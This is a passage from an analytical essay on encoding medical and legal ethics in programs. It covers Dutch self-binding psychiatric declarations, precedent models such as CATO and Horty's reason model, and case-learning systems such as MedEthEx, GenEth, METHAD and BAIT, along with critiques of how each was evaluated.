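A self-binding declaration removed that freedom in stages. A patient aged 16 or over who was able to decide about treatment drew up the declaration with a psychiatrist. It described the circumstances that should trigger admission, the treatment, and its length, up to six weeks. An independent psychiatrist then had to confirm that the patient understood the consequences and that the treatment could restore the patient's ability to judge their own interests. The declaration was valid for a year and could be renewed. A patient who wanted to withdraw it against the psychiatrist's wishes needed a new statement from an independent psychiatrist.

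If the patient later fell ill and refused to go to hospital, the psychiatrist or someone the patient had named could ask the public prosecutor to take the matter to court. Another independent psychiatrist had to certify that the agreed circumstances had arisen. The judge had five days to decide. Staff could then give only the treatment in the declaration, and they had to discharge the patient when the authorised period ended, or earlier if he or she could weigh up treatment again.

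These rules supply the time limit that the formulas lack. They also require the patient's earlier consent, which has no variable in the model. The Tweede Kamer memorandum states that a choice the patient made freely takes priority over a refusal that comes from a will damaged by illness. Admission is based on the patient's own wish and does not require danger.

Two alcohol-dependent patients could have the same six scores and the same prospects, and neither be dangerous, but only one might have signed a declaration. The formula treats them alike and, if the coder looks far enough ahead, favours coercion for both. Under the *Wet Bopz*, a judge could authorise it only for the patient who had signed. So a program that matches the ruling on that patient may do so for a reason that would give the wrong answer for the one who had not. A coder could avoid this by scoring coercion that the patient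 had asked for as a smaller violation of his integrity, but then the coder would be applying the law and the program would only be doing the addition.

The agreement is also less independent than it looks. The memorandum names the ethicist Berghmans, who wrote the essay on autonomy in psychiatry with Widdershoven, as an important advocate of self-binding in the years before the bill. Widdershoven later helped to build the model. A model built on the essay's view of autonomy would be likely to match a ruling under a law that Berghmans had argued for.

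Patients' views of such coercion afterwards can help show whether the later gain in autonomy is real. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham, Widdershoven and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had a declaration, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most patients and professionals named greater autonomy as the main benefit. A psychologist described a patient whose stay could double in length if her medication was delayed. The policy expert said the declaration alone sometimes gave people enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily.

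This is encouraging evidence for self-binding, but the researchers found the patients through professionals who already worked with declarations, and all seven had chosen to sign one. Their experience can't show that people who never agreed to coercion would be as glad of it later. Declarations have also remained rare. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) warned that too many detailed rules could undermine the patients self-binding was meant to empower.

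### The law that came afterwards

For psychiatric patients, the Netherlands replaced the *Wet Bopz* in 2020 with the Wvggz, a law on compulsory mental health care. Nauta and Meynen explain in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (2025) that a judge now asks whether the patient has a mental disorder, whether it creates a risk of serious harm, and whether the proposed care is proportionate. Compulsory care must be a last resort. A competent patient's objection prevails unless his life is in danger or he poses a serious risk to others.

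Some of this brings the law closer to the model. One purpose of compulsory care under the Wvggz is to help patients regain their autonomy as far as possible, which is the long-term argument that Pontier and colleagues found in the earlier rulings. Nauta and Meynen think the idea is valuable, but they report that the law has created a lot of paperwork and has not reduced coercion so far.

Other changes would require a programmer to re-encode the old cases. Under the *Wet Bopz*, all compulsory psychiatric care took place in hospital. A judge can now authorise forced medication or supervision at home, so a dilemma that once had two options, admission or nothing, may have several. A program that reproduced the earlier ruling could choose an option that a judge today would reject because a milder one exists.

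Self-binding survived the change of law, but its procedures remained slow and complicated. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* points out that a psychiatric patient's advance refusal of treatment is overridden if the patient meets the criteria for compulsory care. A patient can therefore commit to future treatment more securely than they can refuse it in advance. The autonomy formula lacks this asymmetry because it has no variable for either kind of advance wish.

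### From the right choice to the likely choice

Pontier and colleagues also wanted to explain why people so often fail to do what a moral calculation recommends. In *Moral Coppélia*, they joined the moral sum, with justice now added as the least important of four duties, to the emotional character simulation from which it came. The combined program chooses the action that it expects to find most satisfying:

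Expected satisfaction = (weight × morality) + (weight × expected utility) + (weight × expected emotional effect)

Expected utility is what the simulated character would gain for itself. The emotional term is high if an action would bring the character's emotions close to the levels it prefers. To calculate this, the program blends the character's current emotions with those that the action is likely to cause. The emotional part of the program therefore carries information from one moment to the next, which the autonomy score does not.

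The group used a pair of thought experiments to show what emotion adds. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a track where it kills one person instead, but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Both actions kill one person to save five, so a purely rational moral calculation cannot explain the difference. Pontier and colleagues attribute it to an emotional response to the stranger, who is standing close by. The combined program reproduces both choices.

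They offer a parallel from nursing, in which a carer must choose between helping one patient who needs the toilet and five who need feeding. Many people would help the five, unless the one was their own daughter. This is a believable account of how a parent would act, but a poor model for a court, because a judge would have to step aside if the patient were their daughter.

For their largest test, the researchers asked 153 people how likely they were to make a criminal choice in each of four scenarios. The participants also rated how risky the choice seemed and how bad it would make them feel, and completed a measure of honesty and humility. The researchers then simulated each participant. The participant's honesty and humility score determined the weight of morality in the simulation, and the ratings of risk and feeling informed the other two terms.

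The researchers tuned the program on half of the participants and used it to predict the choices of the other half. The full program predicted these choices better than versions that used only its moral, rational or emotional part.

But success now meant predicting what participants said they would do. If a participant said that he would probably commit the crime, the program was correct if it predicted that he would, and it made that prediction by giving morality less weight. The same adjustment could raise a program's rate of agreement with judges. If judges tend to favour the patient in the courtroom over people they never meet, a program with an emotional term would match more of their rulings than one that weighed only the duties, because it would copy their bias.

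## How can a precedent be encoded so that it binds the next decision?

The Dutch program agreed with three court rulings but stored none of them. A fourth ruling would change nothing unless a programmer altered a number in the program's weights or formulas by hand. That change might undo an earlier match, and nothing in the program would show that it had. By contrast, later judges in courts that follow precedent have to reach the same result in relevantly similar cases or point to a difference that justifies another.

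Researchers in AI and law, a field that builds computer models of legal reasoning, have been trying since the 1980s to give programs a memory of precedents. They store each case as the factors favoring each side, the outcome, and sometimes the judge's reason.

### Arguing from factors

The best-known early programs are HYPO and its successor CATO, which deal with American disputes over stolen trade secrets. CATO has 13 factors that favour the company that says it lost a secret and 13 that favour the company it accuses (Bench-Capon, 2021, *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*). For example, the accuser's case is stronger if the accused bribed one of its employees, and weaker if the accuser had told outsiders the secret. Each factor is either present or absent and has no weight.

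CATO builds arguments about a new case in three steps. One side cites a precedent that was decided in its favor and shares as many factors as possible with the new case. The other side cites a precedent with the opposite outcome, or points to a difference that weakens the comparison. The first side then tries to explain the difference away. In an example Bench-Capon discusses, a company whose rival bribed an employee cites a case won against a rival who had used deception. The rival objects that it deceived nobody. The company replies that bribery plays the same role, since both are improper ways to obtain a secret. The strength of this reply depends on how closely CATO's hierarchy of factors groups bribery with deception.

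The same method could set E's case against BG's. A hospital that wanted to keep feeding BG by force would cite E's case, in which the judge ordered treatment although E too had pleaded for it to stop. BG's lawyers would answer that an expert in E's case thought an untried treatment might work. This exchange is more informative than two totals from a weighted sum, but it doesn't settle who should win. To be bound by precedent, a program also needs a rule for when an old case decides a new one.

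### What a ruling commits later courts to

The philosopher John Horty has worked out two rules for how a precedent binds later decisions, the result model and the reason model. Mullins (2026) sets out both in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. A case consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the court's reason, which must be one or more of the factors favoring the winning side.

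In an invented case, a woman refuses a blood transfusion. She has capacity, and her refusal follows from a belief she has held for decades. Both facts count in favor of respecting the refusal. She will probably die without the blood, which counts in favor of giving it. The court respects her refusal and cites her capacity as its reason.

The result model does not use that reason. It requires the same outcome only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning that every factor that favoured the winner is present again and no new factor favours the losing side.

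Under the reason model, the court has ranked its reason above everything on the losing side:

{likely death} < {capacity}

The same ranking holds for any larger set of factors that includes capacity. A later court may make any decision whose ranking doesn't contradict one already recorded.

Suppose a second patient has capacity and will probably die, but formed her objection only a few weeks ago. Under the result model, the court is free to rule either way, because a factor that helped the first patient is missing. Under the reason model, it must respect the refusal. Likely death is the only factor against her, so a court that ordered the transfusion would have to rank {capacity} < {likely death}, the reverse of the first ruling.

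A third patient is like the second but has dependent children. The court may distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because of a relevant difference. If the court orders the transfusion because of the children, it ranks {capacity} < {dependent children}, which contradicts no earlier decision. The court could not give likely death as its only reason.

| Case | For respecting the refusal | For transfusion | Result model | Reason model |
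|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Capacity, long-held belief | Likely death | Decided for refusal | Decided for refusal, because of capacity |
| Family also supports the refusal | Capacity, long-held belief, family support | Likely death | Must respect | Must respect |
| Recent objection | Capacity | Likely death | Free | Must respect |
| Recent objection, dependent children | Capacity | Likely death, dependent children | Free | Free, but a transfusion needs the children as part of its reason |

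The wording of the new reason can change the next decision. Suppose a fourth woman, who has capacity and dependent children, refuses a transfusion that would only speed up her recovery. If the third court relied on the children alone, the fourth court must order the transfusion. If the third court relied on both the children and the patient's likely death, the fourth court may decide either way. Both versions of the third ruling have the same facts and outcome, so a program that stored only those could not distinguish them.

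The reason model can also handle the six treatment refusals that no plain set of weights could match on the Dutch scale. A programmer could make "the patient refuses" one factor and "the refusal is fully autonomous" another. The religious patients' cases would then establish that full autonomy ranks above harm and lost benefit, while the cancer patient's case would establish that harm ranks above a refusal that is only partly autonomous. These rankings don't conflict, because they concern different factors, and the other three cases are consistent with them, so the model needs no bonus for full autonomy.

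The stored cases could correct the Dutch program on the one form of refusal where it broke the Andersons' rule, in which a partly autonomous patient faces moderate harm but no loss of benefit. Whether they do depends on the reason someone records for trying again with the cancer patient. If the reason is harm alone, the reason model requires the health worker to try again here too. If it is harm and lost benefit together, the model does not require another attempt.

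### Disputes about the reason

Both models take the factors and the reason for a decision as given, but real judgments are less clear-cut. Cohen gave several reasons in BG's case, and it is debatable whether the decision would have been the same without any one of them.

Small coding choices can make the recorded cases contradict each other. If a coder recorded only what E and BG had in common (a wish to stop, parents who agreed, and the danger of death), the two cases would have identical facts but opposite outcomes. Adding the untried treatment as a factor in E's case solves this under the result model. Under the reason model, the coder may also have to make it part of the reason for treating E. If the reason were the danger of death alone, that danger would outrank the patient's wish and the parents' support in E's case, but those two factors would outrank the danger in BG's case, where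 they are coded as the reason.

Later courts can also reinterpret the reason for an earlier decision. The court that hears the second transfusion case might say that the first court relied on capacity and long-held belief together. The first ruling would then establish only that the two combined outweigh likely death, and the second patient, who lacks the belief, could not benefit from it. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The House of Lords used it to escape an old doctrine that stopped workers from suing their employer over injuries caused by colleagues. It read the earlier cases as limited to colleagues engaged in the same activity.

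Horty doesn't accept this as a legitimate way to distinguish a precedent, because he thinks it amounts to overruling. Mullins agrees that it is a kind of overruling, but a restrained one, since the old case's outcome has to stand and the new reason has to fit that case's facts. He also proves that if courts may do it without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model, because every precedent can then be narrowed until it covers only cases at least as strong as itself. A program therefore gains nothing by storing a precedent's reason if anyone who dislikes a result can edit that reason.

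The second court could also treat the newness of the objection as a factor in favour of transfusion, which would let it distinguish the precedent openly. Whether this is fair depends on whether a recent objection is a reason to override a patient or merely lacks the support that a lifelong belief would give. CATO includes only one pair of opposing factors of this kind, in which taking security measures helps one side and taking none helps the other. Mullins gives the example of bribery, which counts against a company accused of stealing a secret, although the absence of bribery does not count in its favour. He also warns against inferring that a fact was absent because the file doesn't mention it. A judgment may omit how long a patient has held her beliefs only because nobody disputed the point.

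Medical facts also tend to come in degrees. An encoding with only yes-or-no factors would have to record each risk of death, whether 5% or 95%, as "likely death" or leave it out. When logicians first extended the reason model to facts of degree, it again became equivalent to the result model, and keeping the two models distinct required a further change.

### Keeping capacity separate

The transfusion example departs from English law in one respect. An English court could not use the third patient's children as a reason to order her transfusion, since she has capacity. The model allows the order because it treats capacity as one factor among others, and a new factor can outweigh any of them.

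Later programs in the CATO tradition suggest a remedy. Bench-Capon describes a design that starts from fixed logical rules and uses precedents only to decide whether each condition in the rules is met. A trade secrets claim, for example, raises two main issues, each with its own factors. The accuser has to prove that the other side misappropriated the information, while the accused has to prove that the information was not a trade secret. A medical version could ask first whether the patient has capacity. If so, the refusal would stand, and the program would leave the dependent children out of the comparison. If not, it would consider the patient's best interests, using a different set of precedents.

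Dividing cases by issue also makes more of them usable as precedents. In one of Bench-Capon's examples, a dispute over a cocktail recipe helps to decide whether information counts as secret in a bribery case, even though nobody in the recipe dispute was bribed. Similarly, a ruling on whether anorexia prevented one patient from weighing information could guide a decision about another patient's capacity, even if the two patients' best interests had little in common.

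It is less clear how far down the division should go. A finding that someone lacks capacity rests on narrower findings, for example that she could not use or weigh the information, and these rest on what she said and did. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty (2023) defend a version of the reason model that includes such middle layers, against Bench-Capon's view that these layers play no part in how precedents constrain later courts. The middle layers look valuable for medical cases, because a coder who enters "has capacity" as a single fact has already made the most difficult judgement, much as the person who scored the patient's autonomy did in the Dutch program.

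### When precedents conflict

Horty's original models assume the stored cases are consistent, which is unrealistic for any large body of rulings. Suppose another court, unaware of the first transfusion ruling, orders blood for a capable patient who recently objected, because she will probably die without it. The file now ranks capacity above likely death and likely death above capacity. The old test would then rule out every possible decision, since the file would remain inconsistent whatever the next court did.

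Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studies a less strict test suggested by Horty, under which a new decision must not add any contradictions to those already in the case base. In the transfusion example, a court facing another capable patient with a recent objection may now decide either way, because past cases already support both rankings. But if the patient also has a long-held belief, the court must still respect her refusal. Ordering the transfusion would rank likely death above capacity and long-held belief combined, which no court has done. One bad ruling therefore has a limited effect on later decisions. Canavotto proves that this test always permits at least one decision, however inconsistent the past cases are.

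The test is also practical to run. With CATO's 26 factors, comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would take about 67 million checks. Canavotto found a shortcut in which the number of checks depends on the number of cases instead, and with 100 rulings on each side it needs at most 300 checks.

This approach gives all rulings equal weight, but real courts have a hierarchy, and some rulings lose their force. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, add the date and court to each case. They exclude a precedent if its court has no authority over the deciding court, or if a court with the power to overrule it has done so. A court may also ignore one of its own rulings if that ruling was *per incuriam*, meaning that it went against a binding precedent without the authority to do so. If the remaining precedents conflict,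 the most recent decision of the highest court prevails.

They illustrate this with an abstract example based on the English civil courts, in which the High Court has to decide a case with six relevant earlier rulings. Four favour the plaintiff and two the defendant. Two of the six come from county courts, whose rulings don't bind anyone. Another two don't count because one is a Supreme Court decision that the Supreme Court itself later overruled, and the other is a lower court's ruling that then defied the Supreme Court's new position. This leaves one ruling for each side. The defendant's comes from the higher court, so the defendant wins, although a simple count would have favoured the plaintiff. A program that learned only from the outcomes, without the courts or dates, could easily get this wrong.

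Whether a ruling still binds can depend on a chain of other rulings. If a court ignores a binding decision when it overrules a precedent, the precedent comes back into force. The program therefore has to trace each ruling back through the cases it should have followed. However, a lower court stays bound by a higher court's decision even if the higher court ignored a binding decision in making it.

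The method doesn't always give a single answer. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024), an earlier version of the work, shows that it gives one whenever at least one binding precedent remains and the leading precedents have a strict order in time. But two rulings from the same week can count as simultaneous, since neither court could have read the other's reasons. If two such rulings conflict at the top of the hierarchy, the program returns both outcomes.

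These rules discount a binding ruling only if a court has overruled it or it did not follow a binding precedent. So they also fail to cover the weakness Peel found in BG's case, where nobody had argued the relevant point.

A file of precedents can also be used to check a program that works in some other way. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) shows that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier (a program that sorts cases into outcomes) could reproduce all of them while obeying one condition. If the classifier decides a case for one side, it must decide for the same side when that side's position gets stronger. Auditors can test a program for violations of this condition. For example, a program violates it, whatever its overall agreement rate, if it respects a capable patient's refusal when she is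 likely to die but overrides it when the danger is removed and nothing else changes.

### From court cases to ethics cases

Machine ethics has occasionally borrowed from this tradition. Tolmeijer and colleagues list case-based reasoning as a separate technique alongside logic, probability, learning and optimisation. A program that uses it assesses a new situation by comparing it with earlier ones.

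Two of the earliest examples are by the computer scientist Bruce McLaren. Truth-Teller, which he developed with Kevin Ashley, the creator of HYPO, compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. It lines up the reasons for and against in each and writes a short account of the important similarities and differences. Professional ethicists graded these accounts. SIROCCO, a later program, uses decisions by the ethics board of an American engineers' society. For a new case, it retrieves past ones that seem relevant and suggests which provisions of the society's code apply. McLaren compared its suggestions with the cases and provisions the board had cited.

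McLaren wanted to leave verdicts to people, so neither program gives one, and neither has an agreement rate like the Dutch program's six out of six. The tests measured whether the programs identified the considerations an expert would identify. This is arguably a better test of moral understanding than a choice between two options, since a program can make the right choice for the wrong reason. But the tests don't show how either program would weigh those considerations, and nothing in either program requires the next decision to be consistent with the last one.

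Canavotto and Horty want decisions to bind later ones. With the philosopher Eric Pacuit, they propose to build machine ethics on the reason model. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) contains an outline of the plan from a seminar in Germany. People would settle particular cases and state their reasons, and the machine would build its ranking of reasons from those decisions. The proposal combines bottom-up and top-down design, because the content comes from cases while the rule for staying consistent with them is fixed in advance.

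They suggest a robot childminder as an application. Suppose one parent lets a nine-year-old stay up to watch television because she is old enough, even though she hasn't finished her dinner. The robot would have to give her twelve-year-old brother the same permission on a night when he leaves his dinner too. If he also hasn't done his homework, the earlier decision no longer determines the answer, and the other parent can decide either way. Neither parent has to write a full set of rules or assign a number to homework.

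Horty had made a similar case in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, which describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons, each adding a little as cases arise. In a hospital, the contributors might be an ethics committee or a series of judges. This approach is appealing because people who disagree about moral theory can still add to the same ranking. However, it gives considerable power to whoever decides first, since later contributors have to work around that ranking unless they can find a new factor or have the authority to overrule it.

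Canavotto (2023) presented the plan at an early stage, with a list of open questions, in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, a talk at the University of Maryland. Entering the cases by hand is one obvious obstacle. The AXAIS project, led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis, aims to reduce that work by using language processing to translate large collections of norms into a form that a machine can apply and explain. Its funder, the WWTF in Vienna, gives traffic regulations as the example.

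None of these systems appears to have been run on medical rulings. CATO handles trade secrets, SIROCCO handles engineering, and the recent formal work uses invented or abstract cases. The 40 capacity disputes that Ruck Keene and colleagues reviewed could serve as a first test, although the five with mixed findings would have to be split because a case in these models has only one winner. The test would also need a different score from the Dutch one. With 40 cases and a few dozen factors, the precedents would often leave the program free to decide either way, and counting those cases as agreement or as error would be misleading. English judges also treat the outcome of a capacity or best-interests case as specific to the person concerned, so a program bound by earlier outcomes would follow a stricter rule than the judges it was meant to match.

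## Can a program learn its moral rules from decided cases?

A learning program finds a pattern in decided cases and extends it to new ones. It therefore gives an answer even where the stored cases don't settle the matter and a program that follows precedent has none. Its designers don't have to pick the weights by hand, as Pontier and Hoorn did. But a small set of verdicts usually fits many patterns, so the choice between them has to rest on something other than the verdicts.

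### A rule from four refusals

Pontier and Hoorn ordered their weights by a rule that an earlier program, MedEthEx, had learned from four of the six treatment refusals. For each case, Anderson and colleagues scored both options on every duty, subtracted the wrong option's scores from the right one's, and gave the program the differences. For the cancer patient who denies his illness, trying again scores 1 on non-maleficence, 1 on beneficence and -1 on autonomy, and accepting his refusal scores the opposite on each. Trying again is the right option, so the differences are (2, 2, -2). Swapping the options gives (-2, -2, 2), a negative example, which the finished rule must reject.

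MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a technique that looks for logical rules that hold for every positive example and no negative one. Its rule is a list of clauses, each setting minimum differences, and an action counts as better than its rival if it satisfies any one clause. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes in detail how a successor program searches for such a rule. The program starts with minimums so low that every example passes, then raises them until no negative example does. If this excludes a positive example, the program adds another clause to cover it.

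| Training case | Difference (non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy) | Clause: the better action needs |
|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | (-4, -4, 3) | Autonomy at least 3 |
| Relief of virus symptoms, false rumours | (0, -2, 2) | Non-maleficence at least -1, beneficence at least -3, autonomy at least -1 |
| Chemotherapy, denial of cancer | (2, 2, -2) | Non-maleficence at least 1, autonomy at least -2 |
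| Removal of facial growth, probable depression | (0, 4, -2) | Beneficence at least 3, autonomy at least -2 |

The clause for the cancer patient has no condition on beneficence, although the treatment would have benefited him. Trying again with the virus patient has the profile (0, 2, -2), and the ethicists call that the wrong choice. This profile differs from the cancer patient's only in harm, so the program had to use harm to separate the two cases. Once it had done so, it didn't need a condition requiring benefit as well.

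The Dutch program broke the Andersons' rule on only one form of refusal, that of the tablet against a moderate injury. In that case, trying again has the profile (2, 0, -2), which satisfies the cancer patient's clause, so MedEthEx recommends trying again.

The four training verdicts don't settle this case. A clause requiring at least 1 on both harm and benefit would also have fitted them, but would have left MedEthEx with no answer for this patient. Anderson and colleagues trace the program's choice to their implementation's bias towards restricting as few duties as possible. Pontier and Hoorn took the resulting rule for the consensus of medical ethics, but this part of it comes from that bias. Anderson and colleagues still found the result plausible, partly because Ross also considered harm worse than lost benefit.

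The four clauses, learned from four cases, give exactly one answer for each of the 18 possible forms of the dilemma. Anderson and colleagues did not report asking outside ethicists about the other 14 forms.

### Adding duties as cases arrive

Unlike MedEthEx, which had its three duties from the start, GenEth begins with none. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and says which action is right, and the program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. If two cases have the same profile but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name another feature or score an existing one on a finer scale. The rulings on E and BG would produce such a contradiction if a coder had left out the untried treatment, though a person would still have to work out what was missing.

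Anderson and Anderson's main example is a car that can take over from its driver. GenEth learned a five-clause rule from six cases. Under one clause, an action is better if it does more to keep the car in its lane, and under another, if it does more to prevent imminent harm to a person. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. Taking control satisfies the lane clause and leaving the driver alone satisfies the harm clause, so the rule ranks each action above the other. None of the six cases involved a conflict between those two duties. Anderson and Anderson expected further cases to refine the rule, and this one would expose the fault at once, but only if someone thought to enter it.

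To test GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) agreed with the program's. However, about 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers (85%) and disagreed most about treatment refusals.

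Anderson and Anderson thought they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That may be true, but some of the improvement would come from telling the ethicists which features the program had counted. The Andersons also hold that machines should not decide questions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. A builder who followed this rule would have to leave out some of the disputes that reach judges.

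### Sorting cases without giving reasons

Jonathan Dancy, a moral philosopher who rejects all moral principles, suggested that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without them. A neural network consists of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. The philosopher Guarini built one to examine Dancy's idea. It classifies acts as permissible or impermissible, based on short descriptions in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. The descriptions also include a motive or a consequence.

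An early version of Guarini's network learned from 22 cases. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) includes examples in which Jack may kill Jill if this saves innocent lives, but not to make a lot of money. A later version had 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Guarini supplied the verdicts and took no stand on whether the controversial ones were correct. The network learned from four training cases that killing someone to escape an imposed burden is impermissible, and it then rejected all 33 test cases of that kind. It learned from four others that allowing someone to die for the same reason is permissible, and it accepted all 33 test cases of that kind.

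Guarini then tested what the network had learned. It classified a killing with no motive or result as impermissible, and an escape from an imposed burden, with a meaningless blank in place of the verb, as permissible. He had not trained it directly on either input. The network seemed to have learned something close to CATO's factors, with killing counting against an act and escape from a burden counting for it. Guarini concluded, against Dancy, that it had learned moral standards rather than classifying cases without them. He allowed that a factor's strength can depend on the other facts. Planning usually makes a killing worse, but in a war of self-defence careful planning may make it less bad by limiting the killing.

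Guarini also measured how similarly the network represented the cases in its middle layer, before it produced a verdict. One case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network went on to classify it as impermissible. A person who noticed such a mismatch might wonder whether the verdict was wrong, but the network has no means of detecting it.

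This is why Guarini thought learning from cases was not enough. He argues in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013) that the network cannot by itself represent reasons or offer them to anyone. Some further process would have to extract the standards implicit in its connections, argue from them, and revise the classifications where necessary. A network trained on rulings would give an outcome without the court's reason, which Horty's reason model needs to constrain the next case.

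### Twenty inputs and 69 cases

MedEthEx handled one kind of dilemma. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) tried to cover many kinds, including treatment of minors, advance directives, abortion and requests for futile care. Their program, METHAD, uses 20 inputs to advise for or against a medical intervention.

Some inputs describe how the intervention could improve or worsen the patient's life expectancy and quality of life, and how likely each effect is. Others record whether the patient would rather have a longer life or a better one, and how much risk the patient will accept. METHAD's inputs for autonomy are the patient's age and decision-making capacity, which has four levels instead of the usual two. If capacity is impaired, they also include how well an advance directive fits the present decision and how much a surrogate knows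 about the patient's wishes. Meier and colleagues left out justice because countries distribute health care on such different principles that any formula would have favoured one system.

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which people give each unit a meaning, such as "autonomy" or "follow the patient's preference". The connections between units can be positive or negative, and strong or weak. At each step, every unit adds up the values that reach it, weighted by the connections, and an S-shaped function converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values settle. The value of the last unit is its advice, from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour).

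A genetic algorithm sets the connection strengths. It starts with random sets of strengths and keeps those whose outputs come closest to the given answers. It then combines these into a new generation, with occasional random changes, and stops when the results are good enough or no longer improve.

Meier and colleagues wanted METHAD to imitate clinical ethics committees, but they collected 69 cases from casebooks rather than from the records of a particular committee. Where a casebook gave no preferred solution, their own ethics team entered what a committee would most likely have decided, so METHAD learned partly from predictions about committees.

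The cases were divided three times, each time with two thirds for training and the rest for testing. Because the algorithm involves chance, ten versions of the program were trained on each division. On average, the program agreed with the given answers in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
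| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |

Some of the gap between training and testing arises because METHAD has 54 connections and each division left about 46 original cases to set them. A program with more connections than cases can fit its training cases without finding a pattern that applies to new ones. The mental health result is worse than tossing a coin, but three cases are far too few to show that METHAD is bad at psychiatry. The Dutch program's three matches with judges are no stronger evidence that it is good at psychiatry.

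Early on, when a fully capable patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, METHAD's output was 0.3 to 0.6 too favourable to treating the patient anyway. In many of its training cases, the decision was to treat when treatment offered a large gain in life expectancy at little risk, and the program had not learned that a refusal could outweigh such a gain. Pontier and Hoorn met the same problem with their religious patient and solved it with a bonus for full autonomy. Meier and colleagues solved it by adding altered copies of cases in which autonomy decided the outcome. In both projects, people who knew the right answer adjusted the program until it gave that answer.

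The general method also used altered copies of cases, in which Meier and colleagues changed one fact at a time so that the algorithm could learn which facts mattered. This is a sensible way to enlarge a small collection, but it complicates the test. If copies of the same case ended up in both the training and test sets, METHAD would have been tested on cases very similar to those it was trained on. Meier and colleagues explain how they balanced the types of case between the two sets, but not how they handled the copies.

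They anticipate the objection that ethical advice needs empathy and human contact, and reply that for the foreseeable future METHAD should only support human judgement, for example by training students or giving families informal guidance. They accept that some ethicists think morality is more than applying principles, and they would restrict METHAD to settings where people find the four principles appropriate. They also admit that a program cannot take account of a fact for which it has no input, and think larger clinical trials should address this.

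The missing inputs are the most damaging limit for a program meant to match judges' decisions. In Patricia's case, specialist units were turning her away partly because of the court's own ban. This fact was influential, but no standard list of inputs would include it.

### What doctors choose

Researchers can collect verdicts by asking ethicists for the right answer or by running a discrete choice experiment. In such an experiment, they present people with described cases, record their choices, and work out how much each feature influenced those choices. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, used this method to study when intensive care doctors stop life-sustaining treatment. They call their approach BAIT, after the first words of the title. Several of the researchers own, co-founded or work for the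 company that developed it.

Thirty-six doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals each judged 25 hypothetical patients, making 900 choices in total. For each patient, they could continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. The descriptions varied in twelve respects, which became the model's covariates (the facts it uses to predict a choice). Six were age, frailty, life expectancy before admission, the recent course of the illness, the burden of suffering and the expected length of stay. Five concerned lasting damage to the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and gut. The last was whether the patient or family would find the likely disabilities acceptable.

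The model calculates a weighted sum of these facts for each option and converts the sums into probabilities. One example is a 70-year-old who is slightly frail, is not improving, and had a life expectancy of more than five years before admission. The patient's suffering is limited, and the doctors expect a stay of some weeks, with mild heart trouble and moderate lung and neurological impairment. The published weights imply that 56% of doctors would continue treatment, 35% would choose the trial week and 9% would withdraw treatment. If the patient would most likely find the disabilities unacceptable, the figures become 13%, 32% and 55%.

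Thoral and colleagues report a McFadden R-squared of 0.25 and call the fit good. The figure does not mean that the model predicts a quarter of the choices, or that it explains a quarter of the variation in them. It compares the model with blind guessing:

McFadden R-squared = 1 - (log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood of guessing)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the options the doctors chose. Guessing gives each of the three options a probability of one third, for a log-likelihood of -989 over 900 choices. The model reaches -716, for an R-squared of 0.28, which falls to 0.25 after a penalty for its 26 estimated numbers. The model typically gave the chosen option a probability of about 45%, compared with 33% for guessing.

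That improvement is real but modest, and Thoral and colleagues measured it on the same choices they used to estimate the weights. Guessing is also a weak baseline if doctors favoured one option overall. On the other hand, no single set of weights could predict every choice if doctors disagree about the same patient. The fellows, who were still training in intensive care, weighed the facts differently from the specialists, and frailty in particular mattered more to them.

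In the planning sessions, the doctors suggested that the expected length of stay would affect their decisions, but it had no detectable influence on their choices in the experiment. Someone building a program from the doctors' stated rules would probably have included length of stay.

BAIT shows a doctor what percentage of colleagues would choose each option, without recommending one. Thoral and colleagues worry that even this could reinforce majority opinion. They also note that in similar experiments members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to withdraw treatment, so a model trained on the public's choices might give different results for the same patient.

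### If the labels were court rulings

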